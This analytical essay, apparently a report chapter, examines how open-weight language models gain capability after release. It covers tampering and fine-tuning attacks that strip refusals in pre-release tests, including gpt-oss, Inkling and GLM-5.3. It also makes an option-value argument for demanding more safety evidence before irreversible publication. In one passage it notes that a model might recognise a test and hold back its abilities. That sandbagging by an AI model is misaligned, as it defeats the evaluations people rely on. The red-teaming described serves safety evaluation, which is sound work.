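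Two medical trials described in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) show how much a model's measured benefit can depend on how people use it. In the first, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only two percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, which was not a statistically significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. The follow-up trial used the same cases, but the doctor and the AI assessed each case separately before the AI combined their assessments. Doctors' accuracy rose to between 82% and 85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources. If the first trial had been a safety test, the testers might have concluded that the model gave people no material help.

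### Where later gains come from

Post-release enhancement is any later gain in what a released model can do. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed the techniques known at the time and sorted them into five types: tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. To compare gains on different benchmarks, they asked how much more computation a developer would have needed to reach the same score by ordinary training. If C is the computation used to train the original model, and C′ is what an unenhanced model would need to match the enhanced one, then

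compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

For example, researchers fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion parameters to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It then outscored GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation to train, so tool use helped the smaller model more than a 20-fold increase in training computation would have. The table gives an example of each type.

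| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Running cost, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 | None | 10 |
| Scaffolding | An agent that divides up coding tasks and learns from mistakes | Over 10 | None | About 80 |
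| Choosing answers | A second model picks the best of 100 solutions in mathematics | Over 26 | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Data | Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 | About 2.5% | 1 |

Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the computation used to train GPT-4. One percent of that is $500,000 and 0.01% is $5,000, so many more people can afford to improve a model than to train one.

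The gains are rough estimates. Davidson and colleagues took them from other papers, where researchers may have chosen benchmarks that favored their own techniques. Some of the estimates are implausible, including a gain of 1.2 million on one mathematics benchmark. Many gains are also narrow. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions gave an estimated gain of over 3,900 at following instructions, but none on many other language benchmarks. The review is good evidence that cheap improvements were common by 2023, but a poor basis for predicting how large the next one will be.

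Developers now apply many of these techniques before release, so outsiders can't gain from them a second time. But new methods keep appearing, and some old ones become more useful with time. Davidson and colleagues note that training on a larger model's explanations can't improve the largest models, because there is no better model to learn from. For an open-weight model, this limit lasts only until a better model comes out. Anyone with access to the better model can then use its answers to train the old one.

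Users can also devote more computation to each answer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested a simple version of this by letting models write more, condensing long working notes, and allowing repeated submissions. It describes its results as a conservative lower bound because it used only one kind of scaffold and left out more elaborate search methods.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes post-training that makes behavior already within a model's reach more reliable from post-training that extends that reach. If a model already shows an ability occasionally, testers have a fair chance of finding it by sampling enough answers. Sampling can't reveal an ability that somebody adds later, so testers have to train the model themselves to see how easily it learns.

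### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

GLM-5.2 and its successor GLM-5.3, both from Z.AI, show how much post-training can add to an existing model. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that two outside evaluations, by Graphistry and Semgrep, had put GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating security incidents and finding vulnerabilities. Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 seven weeks later. According to the model card *GLM-5.3*, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains come from post-training. A base model is the result of pre-training, before the developer trains it to follow instructions or carry out tasks.

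| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding known vulnerabilities, success rate over 1,507 tasks | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench | Developing attacks on real vulnerabilities, average score over 41 tasks | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, two hours per task | Exploitation tasks solved, out of 869 | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, six hours per task | Exploitation tasks solved, out of 869 | 39 | 130 |

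GLM-5.2 was already good at finding vulnerabilities, and its successor failed about a third fewer of those tasks. The successor improved much more at exploitation, which means turning a vulnerability into a working attack. A tester who concluded in June that GLM-5.2 could find flaws but rarely exploit them might have been right about the released version, but by August that conclusion would have been a bad underestimate of what its base model could support.

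Z.AI describes the cyber capability as "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company expected. Axios reported that Z.AI had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. Both accounts can be true if the company trained the model to find flaws and was surprised by how much better it became at exploiting them. Either way, the developer failed to predict the gain even though it had the base model, the training data and its own staff's experience.

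The scores come from Z.AI, and the model card describes the test settings for GLM-5.3 but not for GLM-5.2, so different settings may account for part of the increase. Z.AI also made these gains with its own engineers, data and computers, so they show what a developer could do with the base model, not what any outsider could have done with GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article about the release of the weights, puts the model's size at about 753 billion parameters. The most heavily compressed version takes up 217 gigabytes and the uncompressed one about 1,500, and training the model needs far more memory than running it.

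But Z.AI published the improved weights after a two-week delay, so outsiders didn't have to repeat its work. Cornelißen notes that a computer costing a little over €10,000 can just about load a moderately compressed version. Improving a model of this size therefore takes much greater resources than using the improved version.

### Worst-case testing and why tampering helps

In worst-case testing, before releasing a model, the developer removes its refusals and trains it to perform the dangerous task. The aim is to find out what others might achieve with the model, while the developer can still decide not to release it. Worst-case testing goes further than the Safety Gap Toolkit, which measures what a model can do once its refusals are removed.

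Tse and colleagues want developers to assess an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning, rather than by how it behaves as released. Casper and colleagues found no such tests in the technical reports of most leading open-weight models. OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of with published results from adversarial fine-tuning before release.

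The best evidence that tampering with a model reveals more capability than prompting it comes from Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They made 64 versions of a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters, using eight methods to suppress its biology knowledge, and added one version published by another team. They attacked each of the 65 models with five prompt-based methods and six kinds of tampering, then compared the biology scores. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt-based attack on 64 models. It also matched or beat the UK AI Security Institute's prompt attacks, which most of the team had not seen, on 60 models.

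The difference could be large. One of the models scored 24% on the biology questions, and the best prompt-based attack raised this to 38%. Tampering raised it to 71%, about the same as the original model's 70%. A tester who only asked questions would have thought most of the knowledge was gone. The fine-tuning was brief, with at most 128 examples and 16 steps.

However, Che and colleagues tested only versions of one small model, and the pattern they found does not always hold. On the ordinary Llama model, with no knowledge suppressed, the best prompt-based attack reached 75% and tampering only 71%. Their experiments show that light tampering recovers hidden knowledge. They provide much less evidence about how far longer training could raise a model above its original level, which is what matters when a developer claims that a model never had the ability.

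Each successful tampering attack shows that a model can do at least what the attack elicited, so a stronger attack raises the lower bound on what people could extract from the model. Strictly speaking, simulated tampering doesn't give the "tighter upper bounds" that Tse and colleagues describe. A tampering result can serve as an estimated upper bound only for people with weaker methods, such as the users of a served model who can't change its weights.

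Che and colleagues compare testing a model by fine-tuning it to designing a building to bear several times the expected load. The analogy fits a served model that users can only prompt, because fine-tuning is a stronger attack than any of them can make. Users of an open-weight model can fine-tune it too, so to keep a safety margin the developer has to test with more budget, data or skill than those users could bring.

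### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss. They imagined an adversary who had machine-learning expertise, could collect specialized data and could spend at least $1 million on computation, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They then took this adversary's role, using OpenAI's most effective internal methods for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and an algorithm strengthens the behavior that earns a reward.

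They started with a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models. Rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests brought refusals close to zero, and could do so without reducing its other abilities. They then trained it separately for biology and hacking.

For biology, they trained the model to search the web while it reasoned. They gave it public and internal biology questions, as well as laboratory protocols with errors that another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted for it to find. For hacking, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a system to find hidden text. The model could use a command line and a browser, but they blocked websites that contained solutions.

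They compared the results with o3, a served model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" capability level in both areas. In biology, "High" means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. They also compared gpt-oss's biology results with those of three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

Training improved the biology scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing. The trained model beat o3 by one point on a test of practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing, but did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four outside tests from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

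Training hardly helped with hacking. The small improvement on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. In simulated computer networks, all the models scored zero unless they received hints. Neither training on a stronger model's successful solutions nor having the model choose among several possible next steps raised scores by more than four points.

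Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model could reach 75% on the professional set, but only with 367 attempts per challenge. They think making that many attempts might be practical for a well-resourced attacker who searches source code offline, but would probably deter one who had to stay unnoticed on a live system.

This was a demanding test for its time, and it is much better evidence than a low score from an unaltered model. Wallace and colleagues still list several ways they may have underestimated what gpt-oss could do. Their training data was fairly small and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws, and their scaffolds were simple. They also didn't continue pre-training on the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out, though they found some evidence that this wouldn't help much, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model that had learned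 from about twice as much biology text.

The hacking result may become outdated sooner than the biology result. Most of the hacking failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, struggling with tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. Developers work on these weaknesses for ordinary commercial reasons, so someone who improves the model as an office assistant may also make it better at hacking. GLM-5.3 improved at coding, long tasks and exploitation together, though it is a different and much larger model.

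Wallace and colleagues didn't give the other open-weight models the same malicious training, so they may have underestimated what those models could do. Their comparison therefore probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to the others. This doesn't affect the estimate of what gpt-oss itself could do.

### Thinking Machines' test of Inkling

In July 2026 the American company Thinking Machines tested its own open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes internal tests of whether the models had dangerous knowledge and could use it, and broader tests of misuse and harmful images and audio. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. FAR.AI looked for dangerous capabilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and awareness of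 being tested. Scale AI and Handshake AI covered general misuse and vulnerable users.

For its worst-case test, the company fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests, then repeated its weapons and hacking tests. It reports that the altered models gave no new help and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The post includes no scores, so readers can't tell how close the altered models came to a dangerous level.

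The company calls this a study of worst-case capabilities, but the training it describes only removes refusals. OpenAI went further and trained its model towards biology and hacking. The Inkling test is therefore good evidence that refusals were not concealing much greater capabilities, but weaker evidence about what a determined team could train Inkling to do. Thinking Machines acknowledges that Inkling was not among the most capable models and that the company will have to change its approach as its models get closer to the frontier.

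### From "we could not" to "nobody will"

To publish safely on the strength of a failed test, a developer has to go from "we could not make the model do this" to "nobody will." A simple calculation shows how large a step this can be. Suppose testers try n substantially different methods and all of them fail, and other people later try m more. Suppose also that every method has the same chance of success, and that before the tests every value of that chance seemed equally likely. The probability that all the later attempts fail too is then

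(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

If 10 methods have failed and 100 more are tried later, the probability that all the later ones also fail is 11/111, or about 10%. If the testers had tried 100 methods without success, it would be about 50%. The formula is too pessimistic for a model that failed every test by a wide margin, because it counts only failures, not how close they came to success. But it is too optimistic in treating later methods as no better than the first ones.

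A large budget makes the inference stronger. OpenAI assumed an attacker who could spend at least $1 million on computation, which very few novices could. But the budget has to account for years of falling prices. If the cost of computing halved every two years, a $2 million training run would cost $500,000 after four years. An attacker can also build on other people's published improvements, so the relevant budget is closer to what everyone has spent improving the model than to what one attacker can afford.

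The budgets that matter do have an upper limit, because someone who can train an equally capable model from scratch doesn't need the release. But training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A wide range of adversaries with budgets between a few million dollars and that amount could spend more than the test did and still benefit from the published weights. Governments are the obvious candidates, although some may already have other ways to get what they want.

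The developer's greatest advantage at release is probably skill. Few outsiders can match OpenAI's reinforcement learning experience or software. Wallace and colleagues also note that assembling some of their biology datasets probably took more expertise than a novice has. A test by such a team is likely to overestimate what most people could do with the model in the year of its release. The advantage shrinks as researchers publish their methods and build tools that make those methods easier to use.

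The developer has less of an advantage in data because it lacks some that others hold, such as a government's collection of unpublished software vulnerabilities. Tse and colleagues include proprietary data among the resources of the most capable actors. Data may become easier to produce. OpenAI used o3 to plant errors in laboratory protocols, and a team with a much stronger model in 2028 might create more realistic exercises in larger numbers.

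Future tools are the hardest part to test. A developer can run a model for longer or try better scaffolds, but it can't test the model with software that doesn't exist yet. It could estimate how much future tools would help by measuring how much older models gain from current ones. Those gains might not carry over to newer models, but the estimate would at least be based on observation.

Finally, a model may fail because it recognises a test and holds back. This is a greater concern as models get better at telling tests from real use. Testers can't easily distinguish such a model from one that lacks the ability by asking ordinary questions. Reinforcement learning gives them a better chance of revealing the ability, because it rewards better attempts and makes the model more likely to repeat them. But if the model never shows the ability during training, there is nothing to reward. Training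 on worked solutions may help, provided the testers have good examples.

### How large a safety margin

A developer can allow for some of these uncertainties with a safety margin, a gap between the best score in its tests and the score at which the model would become dangerous. If G(t) is the gain that people make by time t after release, the model stays below the dangerous level as long as

best test score + G(t) < dangerous score

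Davidson and colleagues proposed a similar idea in 2023, called a "safety buffer," in which protective measures take effect before a model reaches a dangerous level. Tse and colleagues argue that the misuse threshold should be set at a lower capability for open-weight models than for served models, because more people can alter open-weight models and nobody can control their use.

The principle is reasonable, but neither the dangerous score nor G(t) is easy to estimate. No one has established which score on a set of biology questions corresponds to material help for a novice. OpenAI partly avoided this problem by comparing gpt-oss with o3, which it had judged below the "High" level. But the comparison doesn't show how far below that level o3 was. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology, so the gap may have been small.

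The gain can also vary greatly between related tasks. The same round of post-training raised GLM-5.3's score above GLM-5.2's by 7.3 points on CyberGym and 30 points on ExploitBench. If someone had set the danger level ten points above GLM-5.2's score on each benchmark, GLM-5.3 would have stayed below it on CyberGym but far exceeded it on ExploitBench.

Converting gains into equivalent computation doesn't solve this. Suppose each tenfold increase in training computation adds ten points to a score. A technique with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 then adds about 7 points, and one with a gain of 20 adds about 13. Together they add about 20 points if they work independently, but may add little more than 13 if they improve the same part of the task. Davidson and colleagues leave open how much techniques add when combined and how their effects change with model size.

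*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses results from many models to estimate a high level of performance that developers have reached after post-training, given the amount of computation used in pre-training. That level rises with computation more consistently than the scores of base models do. A developer could compare its own model with this level and treat the difference as likely room for improvement. This seems better than choosing a round number for the expected improvement, but the gap between base and post-trained models depends on the task, and past results can't include methods that nobody has invented yet.

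Developers' policies are often vague about how their assessments account for post-training enhancements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 25% on this criterion. The reviewers praised the framework for considering that automated AI research might produce unexpected gains, but wanted more detail on how this affected the assessment. They also pointed out that reasoning models make post-training enhancements a bigger problem, because users can often improve these models by using more computation for each answer.

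The margin also has to last long enough. If a model tests 20 points below the dangerous level and people improve it by 10 points a year, the margin lasts two years. If they improve it by 15 points a year, it runs out after 16 months. The provider of a served model can restrict access when gains come faster than expected, but the developer of an open-weight model is committed to the margin it chose at release.

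## The argument that irreversible release needs more evidence beforehand

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its ability to respond to problems found later. Many people conclude that it should have stronger evidence of safety before publishing a model than before serving the same one. Irreversibility alone doesn't justify this, since a poem posted online can't be recalled either, and it doesn't need a safety case. The argument also depends on several other premises, and most objections are to one of them.

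### The premises

In full, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can undo the release for copies that people have already downloaded.
2. On the day of release, the developer is unsure how much harm the model will do.
3. If the developer waited, and perhaps tested the model in the meantime, it would be less unsure.
4. A dangerous model goes on doing harm for as long as people use copies of it.

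Conclusion: the developer should have stronger evidence of safety before publishing the weights than before serving the same model.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made most of this argument in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), before open-weight models came close to the frontier. They reasoned that once a model is published, nobody can recall it, make users patch it or stop outsiders from retraining it.

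They argued that some highly capable models will be too risky to publish, "at least initially", but expected that these models might become safe to publish later, as safety methods and society's defences improved. The argument is most convincing in this form, as a claim about timing. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to testing in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*. They argue that existing evaluation practices, largely designed for served models, fail to account for the distinct risks of open weights.

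Besides its four premises, the argument depends on the developer being able to choose when to publish, and on the benefits of a delay outweighing its drawbacks. Developers usually can choose, but whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how large those benefits and drawbacks are.

### Option value

Economists worked out the reasoning behind this argument in 1974, for decisions about nature. Suppose a company can log an old forest this year or next, and botanists will find out in the meantime whether a valuable plant grows there. Waiting lets the company use that finding before doing something it can't undo. A calculation that compares only the average profit from logging with the average value of the forest omits this benefit of waiting, so it makes logging now look better than it is.

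Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the term "quasi-option value". It means the value of keeping a choice open for someone who will use later information, minus the value for someone who will ignore it. The prefix distinguishes it from an older idea of option value that rests on slightly different assumptions about irreversibility, according to *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016). Arrow and Fisher accepted that their idea could apply outside environmental economics, wherever uncertainty, information and irreversibility affect a decision. Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year as Arrow and Fisher and called it the "irreversibility effect". A planner who replaces uncertain quantities with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

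Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck extended this reasoning to business investment in 1994. As *Metis AI* (2026) summarizes their argument, making an irreversible commitment with an uncertain outcome and flexible timing is equivalent to exercising a financial option. Committing uses up the option, so the expected gain has to cover the option's value, not just be positive.

The prospect of learning makes caution the better choice in some decision problems but not all, and *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) sets out general conditions under which it does. A choice between publishing and not publishing is simple enough to calculate directly.

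### A two-period example

In this invented example, a model brings a benefit of 10 in each period in which people use it. If it is dangerous, it also does harm of 100 in each period. The developer puts the probability that it is dangerous at p. There are two periods, and after the first, everyone learns whether the model is dangerous, even if the developer has not released it.

The developer can serve the model and withdraw it if it proves dangerous, publish the weights, or wait one period and release the model only if it is safe.

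| Choice in the first period | Total if the model is safe | Total if it is dangerous | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve, and withdraw if dangerous | 20 | −90 | 20 − 110p |
| Publish the weights | 20 | −180 | 20 − 200p |
| Wait one period | 10 | 0 | 10 − 10p |

A dangerous model that the developer withdraws after one period has produced 10 − 100 = −90. If the weights are public, the same loss occurs twice. Serving is at least as good as waiting when

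20 − 110p ≥ 10 − 10p, so 10 ≥ 100p, so p ≤ 10%

and publishing is at least as good as waiting when

20 − 200p ≥ 10 − 10p, so 10 ≥ 190p, so p ≤ 5.3%

For a model with an 8% chance of being dangerous, serving it is worth 11.2, waiting is worth 9.2 and publishing it is worth 4. A developer that checked only whether the benefits of publishing exceeded the harms on average would publish, and would lose 5.2 compared with waiting. If it waited but then published regardless of what it had learned, waiting would be worth only 2. The information gained by waiting is therefore worth 7.2, which is the quasi-option value.

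This result depends largely on uncertainty about the harm. If the model were certain to do harm of 8 per period, the average harm would be the same, but the developer should publish it at once, because the total is again 4 and waiting yields only 2. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, proves more generally that if the possible outcomes spread further apart while their average stays the same, the value of immediate deployment doesn't change, but the value of waiting rises or stays the same.

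Two periods may be too few for a file that people can keep indefinitely. Let b be the benefit and h the harm per period, and let T be the number of periods in which people use the copies. Publishing now instead of waiting one period gains b if the model is safe and loses h − b in every period if it is dangerous. The developer should publish only if

(1 − p) × b ≥ p × T × (h − b)

For a served model, the developer stops the loss after one period, so 1 replaces T however long the service would have run.

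| Periods in which copies stay in use | Highest acceptable chance of danger when publishing | When serving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.3% | 10% |
| 5 | 2.2% | 10% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 10% |

As in the earlier calculation of exposure times, most of the difference comes from how long a problem lasts once it has appeared.

### How strong the test has to be

These limits also show how good a safety test must be. Suppose the developer starts with a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, which is too high for either kind of release. It then runs a test that never fails a safe model and catches a share d of dangerous ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

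0.2(1 − d) / [0.2(1 − d) + 0.8]

Setting this equal to 10% gives d = 56%, and setting it equal to 5.3% gives d = 78%.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 such models are dangerous and all 800 safe ones pass the test. For a served model, at most one in ten of those that pass may be dangerous, so the test can miss 89 dangerous models and has to catch the other 111. Before an open release, it can miss only 44 and has to catch 156. If people will use the copies for ten periods, it can miss only 8 or 9 and has to catch about 96% of the dangerous models.

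The calculation gives both kinds of release the same starting probability of danger, which favors open weights, because a model that is safe behind its provider's filters may be dangerous once somebody retrains it. If the starting probability is 20% for the served version but 30% for the published one, then with two periods of use, a test before an open release has to catch 87% of dangerous models. The developer then needs a stronger test both because it can't reverse a mistake and because the model is less likely to be safe.

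### When waiting teaches nothing

In the example, everyone learns the truth after one period, which is optimistic. At the other extreme, nobody ever learns anything. A developer that waits will then face the same decision with the same p, and publishing in the second period will be worth 10 − 100p. Publishing now is at least as good when

20 − 200p ≥ 10 − 100p, so p ≤ 10%

If a provider would never learn of a danger, the same limit applies to open-weight and served models, because the provider would have no reason to withdraw a served model. Open release then needs no extra evidence, even though it is still irreversible.

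Real cases lie somewhere between. If the truth emerges with probability q, the limit for publishing is

p ≤ 10 / (100 + 90q)

which gives 6.9% for an even chance of learning the truth and 9.2% for a one-in-ten chance. So anyone who uses irreversibility as a reason to delay should be able to say what the developer will learn, and by when.

Watching other open models may not teach much about safety. If a dangerous model had only an even chance of causing visible harm in a year, a year without such harm would lower a 20% estimate that the model is dangerous only to about 11%. *Beyond the Binary* argues that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far should not count as evidence of safety, which is slightly too strong, since the absence is some evidence if misuse would probably have been visible. Deliberate testing can teach more in less time. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Can open-weight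 models ever be safe?* that OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for additional safety testing. It published the weights the following month.

People might also learn only from a model that is in use. Waiting would then be pointless, but publishing would still need more evidence beforehand than serving. Serving the model is still worth 20 − 110p, because the provider can act on what it learns, and the alternative is now to do nothing, which is worth zero. Serving is therefore worthwhile up to an 18% chance of danger, compared with 10% for publishing. With a 20% starting chance, the test has to catch about 11% of dangerous models before serving and 56% before publishing. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* makes a similar point about companies, that uncertainty can raise the value of a trial with limited losses as well as the value of waiting.

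Open release produces information because outside researchers can study the weights. *Exploring cost-benefit analysis* notes that when a project itself produces discoveries, the value of information can favor going ahead, the reverse of what Arrow and Fisher found. But what researchers learn from a published model comes too late to change the decision to publish it.

### Benefits lost through delay

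Delaying release also harms people, as critics of delay point out. Tse and colleagues list people who need to run a model themselves, including those whose sensitive data must stay on their own premises, those without reliable internet access, and speakers of languages that commercial developers may neglect. CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research*, based on more than 250 publications that used open weights and more than 130 that used closed models, identifies eight broad uses of models in research. Five of them require access to the weights, so researchers could not pursue them through an API during the delay.

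The example already charges the developer one period's benefit for waiting. The loss may be greater, because some opportunities don't come back. A doctoral student may finish a thesis with an inferior model, and a company may build its product on a competitor's. Let L be the benefit in the second period that a safe model loses because it arrived late. Publishing now is at least as good as waiting when

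(1 − p)(10 + L) ≥ 180p

and for serving the model, 90p replaces 180p.

| Later benefit lost through delay (L) | Limit for publishing | Limit for serving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3% | 10% |
| 5 | 7.7% | 14% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% |

In the last row, the delay eliminates the whole benefit, so waiting is worth nothing. The objection is right that accepting more risk is justified when delay would lose much of the benefit. But this applies to both kinds of release, and the acceptable odds of danger for publishing are still half those for serving, so the benefit lost to delay doesn't show that irreversibility is unimportant.

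The harm from a mistaken release may also extend to other models. Özcan and colleagues, who favor openness under stricter conditions, warn that a single major misuse could turn the public against open weights altogether. If they are right, a developer that values openness has another reason to wait for better evidence.

### Models that fall out of use

A published model does less harm over time as people move on to better ones. *Beyond the Binary* found in July 2025 that five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. This suggests that new models spread quickly, but it doesn't show how fast people abandon old ones.

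If use halves in the second period, and benefit and harm fall with it, a dangerous release causes a net loss of 90 in the first period and 45 in the second. This raises the limit for publishing from 5.3% to 6.9%. If nobody uses the model after the first period, the limit is 10%, the same as for a served model. Better defences would also raise the limit. If they halved the harm per user in the second period without reducing use, the limit would be 7.1%.

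The objection's weak point is its assumption that harmful use declines as fast as ordinary use. In the forum discussion *How far behind are open models*, a programmer describes sometimes choosing a small open model over a much stronger one because the small one is good enough and easier to supervise. Someone with a harmful purpose could likewise keep using an old model that does what they need. If ordinary use halves but harm stays at 100, the limit falls slightly, to 5.1%, because the model brings less benefit for the same harm.

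Obsolescence may still weaken the argument because harmful users may have better models to choose from. This reason concerns how much a release adds to existing risks, rather than how long its harm lasts.

### Stolen weights

Theft could also weaken the comparison, because a served model cannot be recalled once its weights are stolen. Seger and colleagues expected leaks to be frequent. They noted that Meta's LLaMA leaked a week after the company limited access to selected researchers, and that weights usually fit in a file of less than 256 gigabytes, which people can share easily and without trace. The largest open-weight models now take up about ten times that much space, which slows copying but hardly prevents it.

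The LLaMA leak is a somewhat misleading precedent for a model whose provider keeps the weights on its own computers. Meta had given LLaMA's weights to outside researchers, so anyone with legitimate access could leak them. A provider that doesn't share the weights has far fewer copies to protect, but a government or a dishonest employee might still steal them where an ordinary criminal would fail.

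If there is a 10% chance that someone steals a served model during the first period and publishes it, a dangerous model causes 90 units of harm for certain and has a 10% chance of causing another 90. The limit for serving then falls from 10% to 9.2%. If theft were certain, it would fall to 5.3%, the limit for publishing. The risk of theft is therefore a reason to require more evidence before serving a model that the provider can't protect, but not a reason to require less before publishing one.

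Someone might also steal a model that the developer is holding back. Waiting then offers less protection, which slightly strengthens the case for publishing. With the same 10% chance of theft during the wait, the limit for publishing rises from 5.3% to about 5.5%.

### Whether the standard amounts to a ban

The strongest practical objection is that no developer could produce the evidence. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can reveal that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Krueger did not expect any amount of investment to change this in the foreseeable future. Zhang adds that Anthropic, after extensive testing, could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately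 resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. If a leading company can't rule this out for a model it controls, an open-weight developer seems unlikely to do so for one that anyone can retrain.

The argument requires the probability that a model is dangerous to be below some limit, so this objection would defeat it only if it required proof of safety. In the example, a test that misses 22% of dangerous models is good enough, even though it cannot prove that any single model is safe. Many models can easily meet the limit. If a small model has only a 2% chance of being dangerous, the developer can publish it in the two-period example without further testing. The requirement becomes hard to meet only as models become more capable. At a starting chance of 50%, the test would have to catch 94% of dangerous models. If the figures are right, a developer with a weaker test should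 not publish that model yet.

A harder problem is that nobody knows what share of dangerous models a real test catches. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that it remains unclear how to rigorously estimate a model's worst-case behavior under realistic tampering. To measure the share directly, researchers would need models they already knew were dangerous. As a substitute, they can hide a harmless ability in a model and check whether testers find it, much as Che and colleagues did with suppressed biology knowledge. But such trials provide little evidence about abilities that someone adds to a model later.

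Real tests also fail some safe models. If a test wrongly fails 30% of them, passing it is weaker evidence that a model is safe, so the test has to catch 84% of dangerous models instead of 78%. More importantly, society loses the benefits of every safe model that fails. A test that no safe model could pass would effectively ban release. Those who set a standard should therefore measure how often it rejects safe models as well as how often it accepts dangerous ones.

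*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) proposes weighing how much an evaluation reveals against the burden it imposes, and choosing the less burdensome of two equally effective ones. The example can put a value on what a test reveals. With a 20% starting chance of danger, waiting is worth 8. A test that catches 90% of dangerous models lets the developer publish every model that passes, which is worth

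0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 180 = 12.4

The test is therefore worth up to 4.4, a little under half of one period's benefit. If running it would reduce the benefit by more than that, the developer should wait. A test that catches 78% is worth almost nothing, because it only just makes publishing as good as waiting.

There is little evidence that developers have tried to meet a higher standard and failed. Paskov and colleagues reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one satisfied the evaluation approaches they label PE1 to PE4, and most satisfied none. The one success suggests that the approaches are feasible, at least for a well-equipped developer. The review doesn't show why the others fell short, and smaller companies may lack the money. The approaches also concern how developers test, so a model could satisfy all of them and still be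 too dangerous to release.

Governments have not consistently asked for more evidence before open releases. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that a new voluntary US safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models. If so, the review gives less scrutiny to releases that developers can't reverse than to those they can.

### Precaution in both directions

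There are also reasons to be cautious about restricting open models. The US telecommunications agency, NTIA, concluded in 2024 that there was not enough evidence to show that restrictions on open weights were warranted, or to rule out future restrictions. In their 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues describe a general "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may entrench ineffective measures, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that US rules penalizing open-weight systems would favor closed ones and hand leadership in open models to other countries.

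A developer can reverse a decision to hold back a particular model, but not a decision to release it. Tse and colleagues call open release "one-directional" for this reason. Holding the model back loses the benefit it would have provided in the meantime, and the calculation already includes that loss.

The asymmetry is much weaker for a permanent rule against open weights. Legislators may find such a rule hard to repeal, and by the time they repeal it, researchers may have moved to other work and companies may have built their products on closed or foreign models. Seger and colleagues record the concern that restricted access concentrates control over AI in a few large companies, which may also be difficult to reverse. Option value therefore counts against both the rule and the release. The argument from irreversibility supports withholding a particular model until a particular test is complete.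 Any law based on this argument should have an expiry date or a scheduled review so that legislators can act on what they learn.

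## Whether models already available lower the bar

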